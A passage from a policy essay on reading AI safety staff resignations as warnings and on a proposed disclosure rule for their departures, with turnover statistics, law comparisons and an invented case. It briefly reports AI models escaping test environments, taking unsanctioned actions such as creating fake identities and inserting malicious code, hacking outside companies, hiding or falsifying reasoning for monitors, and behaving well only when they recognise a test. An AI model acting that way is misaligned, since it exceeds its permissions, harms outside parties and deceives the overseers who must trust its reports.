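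Researchers can also find new work easily. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to the data company Zeki. Criticising one developer may make a researcher more attractive to another, whereas a director who protests may be shunned by other boards.

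### What should carry over

Among directors, only surprise departures predicted trouble. Something similar should hold at AI companies, mostly because people who leave out of alarm barely affect the total number of departures if far more people leave for ordinary reasons.

Different facts will predict exits at AI companies, though. Age and long service explain many directors' departures, but few people at Anthropic have worked there long. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) cites an investor's estimate that median tenure is about nine months. Better predictors would be the closure of someone's team, a rival's hiring campaign, or the date on which their shares vest, since many contented employees leave just after vesting.

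Silence from people who leave AI companies should also be weak reassurance. Directors often gave harmless reasons for leaving companies that then did badly, and AI researchers have at least as much reason to be polite, because they may want a job at another developer. The reasons people give can also be incomplete. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a co-founder of Thinking Machines who said the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused position. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve AI. Both accounts can be true, but anyone relying on her explanation alone would not have known about her move to OpenAI.

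The likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for surprise departures of directors is much less likely to carry over, because it reflects how often directors leave to protect themselves and how often listed companies get into trouble. Neither rate applies to AI developers.

### No agreed event to count

Researchers who study directors can count restatements and lawsuits. There is no agreed equivalent for AI developers, although Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists some candidates, including the summer's escapes from test environments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

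Only two of those 19 actions involved an OpenAI model, and most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Yet until Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, people who left AI companies in protest had mostly criticised OpenAI and largely spared Anthropic, as Nolan noted. This doesn't show that safety resignations pointed to the wrong company, because the count of actions depends on which models the institute tested and for how long. The escapes can't be used to distinguish a company that safety staff were leaving from one where they were content, because escapes happened at three rival developers in the same year.

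Share prices will help only a little. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Researchers can now try event studies on both. Surprise departures of directors lowered a company's value by half a percent on average. If a safety resignation did the same to a $2 trillion company, the loss would be $10 billion, but ordinary daily price movements could easily hide it. Share prices also reflect expected profits more than danger to the public, so some investors might even buy if they heard that a model was frighteningly capable.

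Even if researchers agreed on which event to count, they would have too few cases. Suppose the chance of trouble is 22 percent after a surprise departure and 18.8 percent otherwise, as it was for directors. A study would need about 2,500 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the chance after a departure were 50 percent, as in the invented example of the alarmed director, about 33 cases in each group would be enough. AI developers may eventually produce 33 public safety resignations, but these will come from a handful of companies, so the cases will not be independent.

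### Warnings about the industry and beliefs held in advance

An audit firm that resigns from one client usually keeps its others, so its resignation singles out that client as worse than the rest. Directors who sit on several boards make a similar comparison when they leave one. But a researcher has only one employer, and leaving the industry altogether, as Coxon did, doesn't imply that the company is worse than its rivals.

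Moves between developers look more like a ranking of those developers, but pay and hiring affect them too. In 2025, OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, according to a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire (Fortune, 2025). Some may have preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, while others may have wanted shares in a younger, faster-growing company.

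Another problem is that many people take AI safety jobs because they already think AI could be catastrophic, whereas few people become auditors because they expect most accounts to be false. The same belief can later lead safety staff to quit, even if they have seen nothing new. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, mentions prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who considered the safety community's fears overhyped. A reader who agrees with them could take a resignation from a safety team as evidence only of what its members already believed.

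Outsiders can partly get around this by asking what changed between joining and leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on the governance of advanced AI, so he presumably took the risks seriously from the start. A belief he already held can't by itself explain why he left in 2024 and not earlier. He told Goldman that the company's culture had been changing, and that the events of November 2023 settled the matter for him. That month the board dismissed Sam Altman, he returned within days, and three safety-focused board members lost their seats. This is only his account, but some of the changes it describes were public.

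### How many people leave anyway

AI companies have grown so fast that the same number of exits represents a smaller share of staff each year. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* lists 770 employees at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic, apparently in late 2023. In July 2026, LinkedIn showed 10,473 people at OpenAI and 5,567 at Anthropic, according to figures reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. LinkedIn seems to count slightly too many, since Anthropic reported only about 5,300 employees on 30 September in its registration filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

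SignalFire's report gives a rough base rate for departures. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the report covered people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. Two years later, Anthropic still employed 80 percent of its hires, DeepMind 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. If the same share of the remaining staff leaves each month, OpenAI's monthly departure rate is 1 − 0.67^(1/24), or about 1.7 percent, and Anthropic's is about 0.9 percent. At 1.7 percent, a company of OpenAI's current size would lose nearly 180 people a month, and few of them will publicly explain why they left.

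Zeki's more recent figures suggest lower departure rates among researchers and engineers. Nolan reports that in 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 of them for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. Fast hiring raises these ratios as much as loyalty does. If each company's research staff grew that year at its average annual rate since 2022 (97 percent at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic), roughly 1.2 percent left OpenAI each month and 0.3 percent left Anthropic.

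Outsiders have much less information about safety teams. OpenAI's mission alignment team had seven people when the company dissolved it in February 2026, according to Tech Brew. The most useful figure comes from Kokotajlo, who estimated in August 2024 that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked at OpenAI on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities). He dated the departures to that year, so about 14 people left in about eight months, compared with about four expected at a departure rate of 1.7 percent a month.

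Kokotajlo had left in April, so he made his count partly from outside the company, and he could not say why each person left. OpenAI defended its safety record in its reply to Goldman but did not address the numbers. Even if Kokotajlo overcounted by several people, the group was losing members much faster than the company as a whole.

### Three exits in a month

Suppose news breaks that three people have left an AI developer's safety team in one month. How surprising this is depends mainly on the size of the team. The calculation below makes three assumptions:

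- Every member has the same chance p of leaving in a given month, for any reason.
- p is 1.7 percent, from OpenAI's retention figure, or 0.9 percent, from Anthropic's.
- Members decide independently of one another.

The chance that exactly k people leave a team of n is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Subtracting the chances of zero, one and two exits from 1 gives the chance of three or more.

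| Team size | Expected exits at 1.7% | Chance of three or more at 1.7% | Chance of three or more at 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 5.1 | 89% | 51% |

Three exits would be very unusual for a team of 30 but routine for a team of 300. At the higher rate, one would expect more than three from the larger team.

Even a rare cluster of departures is not necessarily alarming, because the shared reason for leaving is often something other than a safety concern. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two colleagues from the AlphaFold team soon followed. Three exits from a small team are good evidence that the leavers shared a reason, but that reason may be a job offer. In August, four senior Google researchers left together to found a start-up, Discovery Loop.

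### The sceptics' case

The prospect of publicity can't explain why some people leave without seeking any, though sceptics can point out that a dire warning brings attention, which can lead to book contracts, donations or a political career. Publicity is also hard to predict, as the very different audiences for Mrinank Sharma and Coxon showed. Kokotajlo described the OpenAI exits of 2024 as people "individually giving up", and he had to guess at many of their reasons, so a good number evidently weren't campaigning.

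New ventures are a more tempting reward. David Silver left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, now valued at $5.1 billion. His was not a safety resignation, but it shows how much a well-known researcher can gain by leaving. Someone with similar prospects could present a career move as a matter of conscience. Outsiders can usually check this by waiting a few months to see where the person goes. But taking a new job does not make a person's factual claims false. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and other people still confirmed his complaint about computing power.

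A stronger objection to treating resignations as warnings is that the memorable cases are a selected sample. Imagine that the industry has ten safety teams of 30 people, each losing 1.7 percent of its members a month. Even if nothing is wrong at any of them, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one team will lose three or more people in a single month during a year. Reporters will write about that team and ignore the other nine. Only a complete record of departures could fully answer this objection.

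Kokotajlo's estimate partly addresses this, because he counted everyone in the group, including those who stayed. At OpenAI's usual departure rate, the chance that 14 or more of 30 people leave within eight months is about 6 in a million. Chance would not explain that even if this were the worst of a thousand teams. Something must have affected this group in particular. It could have been neglect of safety, or just the break-up in May of a team that several of them belonged to.

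Other sceptics accept that leavers are sincere but think resigning is a mistake, because it gives up their influence over the company. Even if they are right, outsiders have no reason to disbelieve those who resign. If anything, giving up real influence is a further sacrifice that makes a warning more credible. Kokotajlo thought that OpenAI was increasingly marginalising people who worked on long-term safety. If he was right, they had little influence left to lose. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar work.

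### Letters, anonymous interviews and whistleblowing

Staff can also warn outsiders without leaving. On 28 July 2026, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. Reported signature counts were 1,134 that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), more than 1,200 on 29 July (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026).

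Unlike resignations, signatures can be measured as a share of each company's staff. According to thezvi's post, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by the first evening. These shares are a poor guide to how worried each company's staff are, because Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, which made signing safe for everyone below him, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

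The letter was also easy to sign because it asks for the means to slow down later without calling for a slowdown now, so people with only mild concerns could support it. thezvi considers it proof that many employees are terrified of what may come next. Some signatories published comments that support this, but the number of signatures alone doesn't. The letter also appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Some signatories may have been responding to the same public news.

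Signing a letter that makes demands of one's own employer is probably riskier. Earlier in 2026, more than 450 people, almost 400 of them from Google, signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, according to Engadget. They urged Google and OpenAI to refuse Pentagon demands to use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Outsiders could learn from the letter which uses these employees objected to, but not how dangerous the models were.

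Anonymous interviews can reveal more about the models themselves. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said the strongest internal models were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

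These sources have more recent knowledge than most people who have left, but readers can't tell what information any of them had access to or what they had to lose. Two dozen is also a tiny share of the roughly 16,000 people at the two companies, and a reporter looking for worried employees will find some. The companies' replies make the account more credible because neither, as Mills reports them, denies that the models are hard to control. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

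A whistleblower who takes documents to a regulator gives it better evidence than a resignation would, but the public may learn nothing unless the regulator acts.

### Questions to ask about a new departure

- Could an observer have predicted it? Only the surprise departures of directors predicted trouble. A vesting date, a closed team or a rival's offer makes an exit less surprising.
- What could the person see? Directors who resigned in conflict were more likely to sit on audit or pay committees, where the disputed figures were. A model tester similarly has better evidence about safeguards than a pretraining researcher.
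- Can anyone else confirm a specific claim? Microsoft eventually confirmed Kokotajlo's report of a test without the required approval, whereas nobody could check Sharma's letter.
- What did the person give up, and where did they go next? Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI.
- How large is the team, and how many others left in the same period? Three exits in a month are rare for 30 people and normal for 300.
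- Was the danger already public? An auditor's resignation after a restatement is weaker evidence than one that comes without warning.
- What changed after the person joined? If the answer is nothing, the resignation may reflect only a belief they brought with them.
- Is the complaint about this company or about AI in general? Coxon's was mostly about AI in general, so it gave outsiders little help in choosing between developers.

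## How a disclosure rule for safety-critical staff could work

Outsiders could answer more of these questions if AI developers had to report the departures of safety-critical staff. American law already requires such reports, but only when the person leaving is a director or top executive of a listed company.

### A head of safety at a listed company

Anthropic became subject to Form 8-K when it went public. It filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). It must now report the departure of a director, its chief executive, its president, its head of finance, accounting or operations, or any "named executive officer" (an executive whose pay it must publish).

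Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives pay figures for both of them and for Krishna Rao, who runs the company's finances. None of the three has a safety job. The full list of executives whose pay is disclosed is probably longer, but it would include a head of safety only if that person were among the best paid and counted as an executive officer, which roughly means making policy for the company or running one of its main functions.

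Rank and pay are poor guides to who knows most about a model's dangers. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, could presumably resign without the company filing anything. If a large grant of shares put a head of safety on the list of people whose departures must be reported, the company would have to disclose the departure and its date, but not the reason. The SEC's proposal to shorten most companies' lists to two people would end even this limited coverage.

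The rules for directors are more useful. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its board. If one of those directors resigned over the release of a model, Anthropic would have to describe the disagreement in a notice. A trustee's resignation for the same reason would probably not require a notice, because trustees are not directors or officers of the company.

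Even with a detailed notice, Anthropic's shareholders could do little except sell, because a single share carries 50.1 percent of their votes and seven co-founders decide how to use it (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Regulators, large customers and the trustees would be better placed to act on the notice.

The rule is even less likely to cover a head of safety at xAI or Google DeepMind, who works for one part of a much larger listed group and so is less likely to be among its top executives. OpenAI will not have to file these notices until it lists its shares.

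### Laws written for AI developers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires large developers to disclose information about their models, but not about which staff have left. They must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

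The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. A company might break this rule if it responded to a safety resignation by falsely claiming that the model had passed every test. The rule probably wouldn't apply if the company said only that the person wanted more time with their family, even if this was untrue.

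SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from taking serious concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not extend this protection to an essay in a newspaper. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), employees who use the required anonymous channel must receive monthly updates, and officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries. These updates create dated records that could show whether someone had raised the problem before resigning.

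New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version protected employees and contractors who raised concerns, but lawmakers removed those protections before the governor signed the final text in March 2026. New York's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap because it covers contractors and dangers to public health, judging by the Institute for Law & AI's comparison of New York and California.

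The RAISE Act also gives a state body the power to write rules, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. It's unclear whether that power covers a rule on staff departures. Any state that tried one might have to defend it in court, since the president threatened in a December 2025 order to sue states over AI laws that the administration considers excessive.

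The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI considers the coverage of relatives important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US senators introduced in 2025, would protect people who report AI dangers or violations to federal officials or their employer. Members of Congress were promoting broader AI bills in late 2026, but none had become law by early December. One of these, Ted Lieu's kill-switch bill, would set requirements for AI models but doesn't address staff departures from the companies that build them.

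| Law or bill | Speech it protects | Disclosure it compels | Notice when safety staff leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K rules | A director's letter of reply | Important company events | Only for directors and top executives |
| SB 53 | Reports to authorities and certain colleagues | Safety frameworks, risk summaries, incidents | None |
| RAISE Act | None specific to AI | Safety protocols, incidents within 72 hours | None |
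| EU AI Act | Reports of breaches of the Act | Technical documentation, serious incidents | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Reports to federal officials and employers | None | None |

### Which posts to cover

A rule could list job titles, such as "head of safety", but companies can change titles whenever they like. Labels can also vary for innocent reasons. Anthropic called Ben Mann a co-founder when it opened an office in mid-October 2026, but less than two weeks later its prospectus did not list him as one. A spokesperson quoted by Dina said his job had not changed.

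A definition based on duties is harder to evade than one based on job titles. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they review risk assessments before deciding to release a model. A departure rule could cover the people who do that work, whatever their titles, and keep covering them for a year after their duties change. This would stop a company from avoiding disclosure by changing someone's title or duties shortly before they leave. There is a precedent in the SEC's view that an officer has in effect left if stripped of enough duties.

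The harder choice is how many people to include. SB 53's "covered employees" are an obvious group, but the term, read broadly, could cover a large part of the workforce. At the rate of 0.9 percent a month estimated earlier for Anthropic, a rule covering 20 posts would produce about two notices a year. The Information has published a chart of 64 people with power at the company, and covering that many posts would still produce only about seven a year. A rule covering a tenth of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would produce more than one notice a week, and most readers would soon stop reading them.

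A reasonable compromise is to require individual notices for perhaps 20 senior posts and only totals for everyone else. This protects junior researchers' privacy. They have less say over releases, and many would not want a government website to record when they changed jobs.

The rule should probably cover outside evaluators too. A firm that tests a developer's models and then gives up the contract is in much the same position as an auditor that resigns, and it knows enough that its reasons are worth asking for. SB 53 requires developers to summarise how far outsiders took part in their assessments, so a careful reader might eventually notice that a firm had left, but would not learn whether it had objected to anything.

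### Which events to report

If the rule covered only resignations, a company that expected someone to resign could dismiss them first, as companies can with auditors. The rule should therefore cover every kind of departure. The company would say whether the person resigned or was dismissed, and the person could dispute the company's account.

Reassignments are more difficult, because people change roles constantly, usually for routine reasons. One workable test is whether the person has lost the power to do something that matters for safety, such as seeing test results or objecting to a launch. When a company dissolves a safety team, as OpenAI did in 2024 and again in February 2026, it should report how many people were on the team and who has taken over each of its tasks. If the company says only that the work will continue elsewhere in the company, outsiders can't tell whether anyone is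 still doing it.

The auditor studies suggest including two more facts, neither of which depends on anyone's honesty about motives. Auditor changes during the year-end audit tend to precede trouble, so a notice should state whether the person was assessing an unreleased model when they left. Companies whose auditors resigned before the company had found a replacement were in worse condition than others, so the developer should file a second notice when it fills the post.

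A broad disclosure rule will produce false alarms, at least at first. Reporters may treat the first notice from a famous company as a scandal when the person left for an ordinary reason, such as moving to another city. False alarms should become less common as notices accumulate, because readers will learn how many routine notices a company files in a normal year. At present, they mainly see the departures that somebody chose to publicise.

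### What the public sees and what the regulator sees

Both sides have reasons to keep a public notice bland, though anyone can read it. A confidential notice can be franker, but it is useful only if the regulator acts on it. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that California's agencies could do much. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law.

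The rule could make some details of a departure public and reserve others for the regulator. The public would learn the post, the date, the kind of exit, the size of the team and whether the company had found a successor. The regulator would also receive the reasons and any documents. This borrows from the Basel Committee's approach to banks' chief risk officers, but makes more facts public. Outsiders could then compare departures across companies even if the regulator did nothing.

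A serious objection to a fuller public notice is that it could reveal trade secrets. The reason for a resignation may be a weakness in an unreleased model, and describing it could help people exploit it. SB 53 handles a similar problem by letting developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it makes them publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The same procedure would work for departure notices, but the regulator would need to read the full versions to catch companies that call embarrassing facts secret.

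Privacy matters most when someone leaves because of illness or a family crisis. The public notice should give no personal reasons unless the person leaving wants them published. Removing the name would help very little, because colleagues would recognise a post that only one person holds, such as head of model evaluation.

The notice also has to arrive in time. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most safety incidents, and a model could already be on sale by then. Form 8-K's limit of four business days would suit departures better, and the deadline could be earlier if a release is due sooner.

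### Who explains the departure

American companies write their own accounts of why directors leave, so they can leave out disputes. Eckstein and Granov propose requiring the departing director to sign the company's account or file a different one. If the company's account omitted something important and the director did not correct it, regulators could penalise both the company and the director. The proposal would also reward directors who later came forward to correct an account they had signed.

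Penalising the leaver makes some sense for a director, who owes shareholders a legal duty and usually has a lawyer. It is harsher on a researcher, who may have to break either a confidentiality agreement or the disclosure rule. An AI version of the rule could require the signature but punish the leaver only for knowingly false statements, not for saying too little.

Signatures would not prevent boilerplate, judging by the standard wording that ICAEW still receives from departing auditors in the UK. Specific disclosures, such as the "reportable events" of American auditors, have worked better. The equivalent for AI staff might be a short set of questions that each leaver has to answer yes or no:

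- In the past year, did you advise against a release or training run that went ahead?
- Did you tell the company that it was not following its published safety framework?
- Did anyone prevent you from running a test or seeing its results?
- Is there any other safety matter that the regulator should know about?

These questions are inferred from the auditor rules, and the last is modelled on the confirmation that Indian directors give. Because everyone has to answer, a worried person can no longer stay silent and be taken for someone who didn't bother to comment.

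Suppose 100 people leave and 10 of them are seriously worried. Seven of those 10 answer yes to at least one question, and so do two of the other 90, perhaps because of a grudge. Of the nine who answer yes, seven are worried, or 78 percent. Of the 91 who answer no to every question, three are worried, or about 3 percent. In the earlier example, where people could choose whether to comment, 10 percent of the silent leavers were worried.

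The result depends on people answering honestly. If only two of the worried people said yes, readers could no longer distinguish them from the two with grudges. A company could also tell departing staff what to answer, which is one reason to let a regulator question them in private.

### Replies, lawsuits and interviews

A departing employee who disagrees with the company's account needs a way to say so publicly. Directors of American companies can already have a letter filed, and an AI rule could give safety staff the same right. But a researcher's letter is more likely than a director's to contain technical secrets, so somebody has to check it before publication. The regulator is a better choice than the company, which could cut the criticism along with the secrets. The regulator should have a deadline of a few days so that the check can't be used to suppress the letter. The company should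 also be able to reply, as Max Stock did in Israel.

Fear of a defamation suit could lead staff to soften their resignation letters. Eckstein and Granov point out that in the United States truth is a defence, and the company has to prove the statement false. But someone who wins may still have to pay lawyers for two years first. Eckstein and Granov suggest "qualified privilege", a defence that protects people who make a damaging statement without malice. It already protects former employers who give honest but unflattering references. Extending it to resignation letters would still let companies sue over deliberate lies, but would protect a researcher who misread a test result in good faith.

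Eckstein and Granov also want the SEC to hold exit interviews with some departing directors and their colleagues, chosen at random, and compare the answers with the company's notice. With 20 covered posts at each developer, a regulator could interview everyone who leaves one. Questioning colleagues is especially useful because it shows whether three people resigned over three separate problems or over the same memo. In an interview, a departing employee can also hand over documents that would be illegal or dangerous to publish.

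The interviewer would have to understand the answers. A researcher might say that a model had behaved well only because it recognised the test, and an official who did not know how to check for that would learn very little. The Institute for Law & AI says California's agencies will need access to specialised expertise to judge such reports.

### Turnover figures

A notice about one person cannot show whether the departure is unusual, so the rule should also require regular totals. Every quarter, a developer could report how many safety-critical staff it had at the start, how many joined, and how many resigned, were dismissed or moved to other work. It should give the same figures for the whole company, since a safety team losing 5 percent of its members in a quarter is unremarkable if every other team loses the same share. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a risk summary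 about every three months, and they could include these figures with it.

Turnover figures are probably the easiest part of the rule to comply with and among the most useful. Their usefulness is again an inference from the finance research, in which Fahlenbrach and colleagues could identify surprising departures only because they also had records of the directors who stayed. The main danger is that a company will redefine the team, for instance by counting hundreds of content moderators as safety staff so that losing five researchers barely changes the turnover rate. Requiring separate totals for each duty in the company's safety framework would make this harder. Groups of fewer than about 10 people could be merged to protect privacy.

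### Paid silence

*A Right to Warn* asked AI companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate against critics by withholding money they had already earned. OpenAI dropped such terms in 2024 after they became public, but a company can adopt new ones. A law could ban terms that restrict criticism about safety while leaving ordinary trade-secret agreements in force.

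A weaker option is to allow these agreements but make the company disclose them. Eckstein and Granov would have companies publish what they pay a departing director. With disclosure, people who leave could still take the money, and readers would know to discount a friendly farewell. But the public still wouldn't learn about the danger, which matters more here than in a dispute about executive pay. It seems better to ban agreements that cover safety matters and require disclosure of any other exit payments.

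The ban would have to cover indirect rewards. A company could offer a well-paid consulting contract that it can cancel at any time, or let former employees sell shares only if it approves of them. Even without a clause about criticism, former employees would understand that they are expected not to criticize the company.

However, a law that let researchers quit and still receive all their unvested shares would make their resignations a weaker signal. A sensible law would protect their vested shares and their freedom to speak, but let them lose their unvested shares as any other departing employee does.

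Paying people to warn raises a similar problem. Eckstein and Granov describe an idea from two other legal scholars, Hamdani and Kraakman, for rewarding directors who resign with a letter setting out their suspicions and what they did about them. At an AI developer, such a reward would tempt departing staff who had no concerns to invent some, unless the regulator paid only after confirming a specific claim.

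### Penalties and the supply of critics

A rule with trivial penalties would probably prompt little disclosure. When Hewlett-Packard failed to disclose a director's disagreement, the SEC only ordered it not to do so again, according to Eckstein and Granov. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower and a large developer up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. New York's maximum will be $3 million for repeat violations. A $1 million fine is less than 0.0001 percent of the value of a $1.5 trillion company.

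Delaying a model's release might enforce the rule better than a fine. The law could bar a developer from releasing a model until it had filed notices for everyone who worked on that model's safety assessment and then left. An honest company could file them in an afternoon, but a company that wanted to hide a departure would have to hold back its product. The regulator would check only that the notices were complete, so a hostile former employee could not block a release just by complaining.

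Any of these penalties might make companies reluctant to hire critics. If a resignation leads to public questions, a cautious executive will prefer candidates who seem unlikely to resign. The company could also give sceptics advisory jobs with no formal duties. The rule can limit the use of such jobs by defining who is covered by their duties instead of their titles, but it can't do much about an unstated preference for hiring agreeable people.

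Penalties can also affect who takes the jobs, as they seem to have done on Chinese boards. Safety researchers can easily find other work, so heavy personal penalties might drive away the people outsiders would most like to hear from. The AI rule should therefore put most of the liability on the company.

### A resignation two weeks before a release

The following invented case uses one version of the rule.

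| Feature | Version in the example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | About 20, defined by duties | Inference from SEC guidance on officers |
| Events | Every exit, loss of safety duties or dissolved team | Inference from auditor dismissals |
| Public notice | Post, date, team size, successor, any model under assessment | Inference from the timing of auditor changes |
| Account of reasons | Leaver signs the company's account or files another | Eckstein and Granov |
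| Yes-or-no questions | Answers published, details confidential | Inference from reportable events and India's rules |
| Interview | Everyone who leaves a covered post | Adapted from Eckstein and Granov |
| Turnover figures | Every quarter | Inference from studies of directors |
| Freedom to criticise | Silence agreements void on safety, earned shares protected | *A Right to Warn* |
| Defamation | Qualified privilege | Eckstein and Granov |
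| Penalty | No release until the company has filed its notices | Inference from weak enforcement of Form 8-K |

The head of model evaluation at a large developer resigns two weeks before the planned release of a model that her team of 25 has been testing. She is not an executive officer, so the company has no duty to file a Form 8-K.

The company has until Friday to publish its notice under the new rule. It reports that she resigned, that she was assessing an unreleased model and that it has not yet chosen a successor. It explains that she "disagreed with colleagues about the testing schedule" and adds that it completed every test its safety framework required. According to the latest turnover figures, one other person left her team in the previous quarter, which is normal for a team of that size.

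She refuses to sign this account. In her answers, she says that she advised against a release and that someone prevented her from running a test, but she does not accuse the company of breaking its framework. The first question concerns releases that went ahead, so she explains that the release she opposed was of an earlier model, in the autumn. Her letter about the new model says that managers cut a test from ten days to three, that the test was of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that she had asked for a month's delay. The regulator removes two sentences describing how the test works and publishes the rest on the following Wednesday, five days before the planned release.

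By then, officials have interviewed her, her deputy and the manager who approved the schedule. They ask who shortened the test and when, and whether she objected in writing. They ask the deputy whether he would have approved the release. They ask about her next job and learn that she has an offer from a rival, but that she told her manager about her concerns before receiving it. Officials still can't tell from these answers whether three days of testing were enough.

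The company says that they were, because AI agents now run the trials much faster. The officials can check this by comparing the number of trials in the company's logs with the 4,000 in the original plan.

Before the resignation, a well-informed outsider thought there was a 10 percent chance that the company had seriously neglected the model's testing. Suppose that the notice, her answers and her letter together are eight times as likely if it had. The outsider's estimate rises to about 47 percent, and the logs can then move it a long way in either direction:

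| What the logs show | Assumed likelihood ratio | Chance of serious neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 3,900 trials | 1/4 | 18% |
| 1,200 trials | 5 | 82% |

In the first case, she was right that the company had cut the schedule, but wrong to infer that it had cut the testing by nearly as much. She did not lie, and qualified privilege protects her if the company sues. In the second case, the company's claim to have completed its tests looks false, and the attorney general could investigate it under SB 53.

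Under this version of the rule, neither the regulator nor the company would have to publish the number of trials, so the public might never learn it. That is a weakness, since an outsider left at 47 percent might reasonably want that number more than anything else in the file. The rule could let the regulator publish a short finding on any specific claim it had checked, without revealing how the test works.

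The regulator could not stop the release either. The company has filed its notice, so it may go ahead on Monday as planned. It must still publish its summary of the risk assessment by then, which readers can compare with her letter. If the company writes only that testing was complete, readers will know from her letter which number to ask for.
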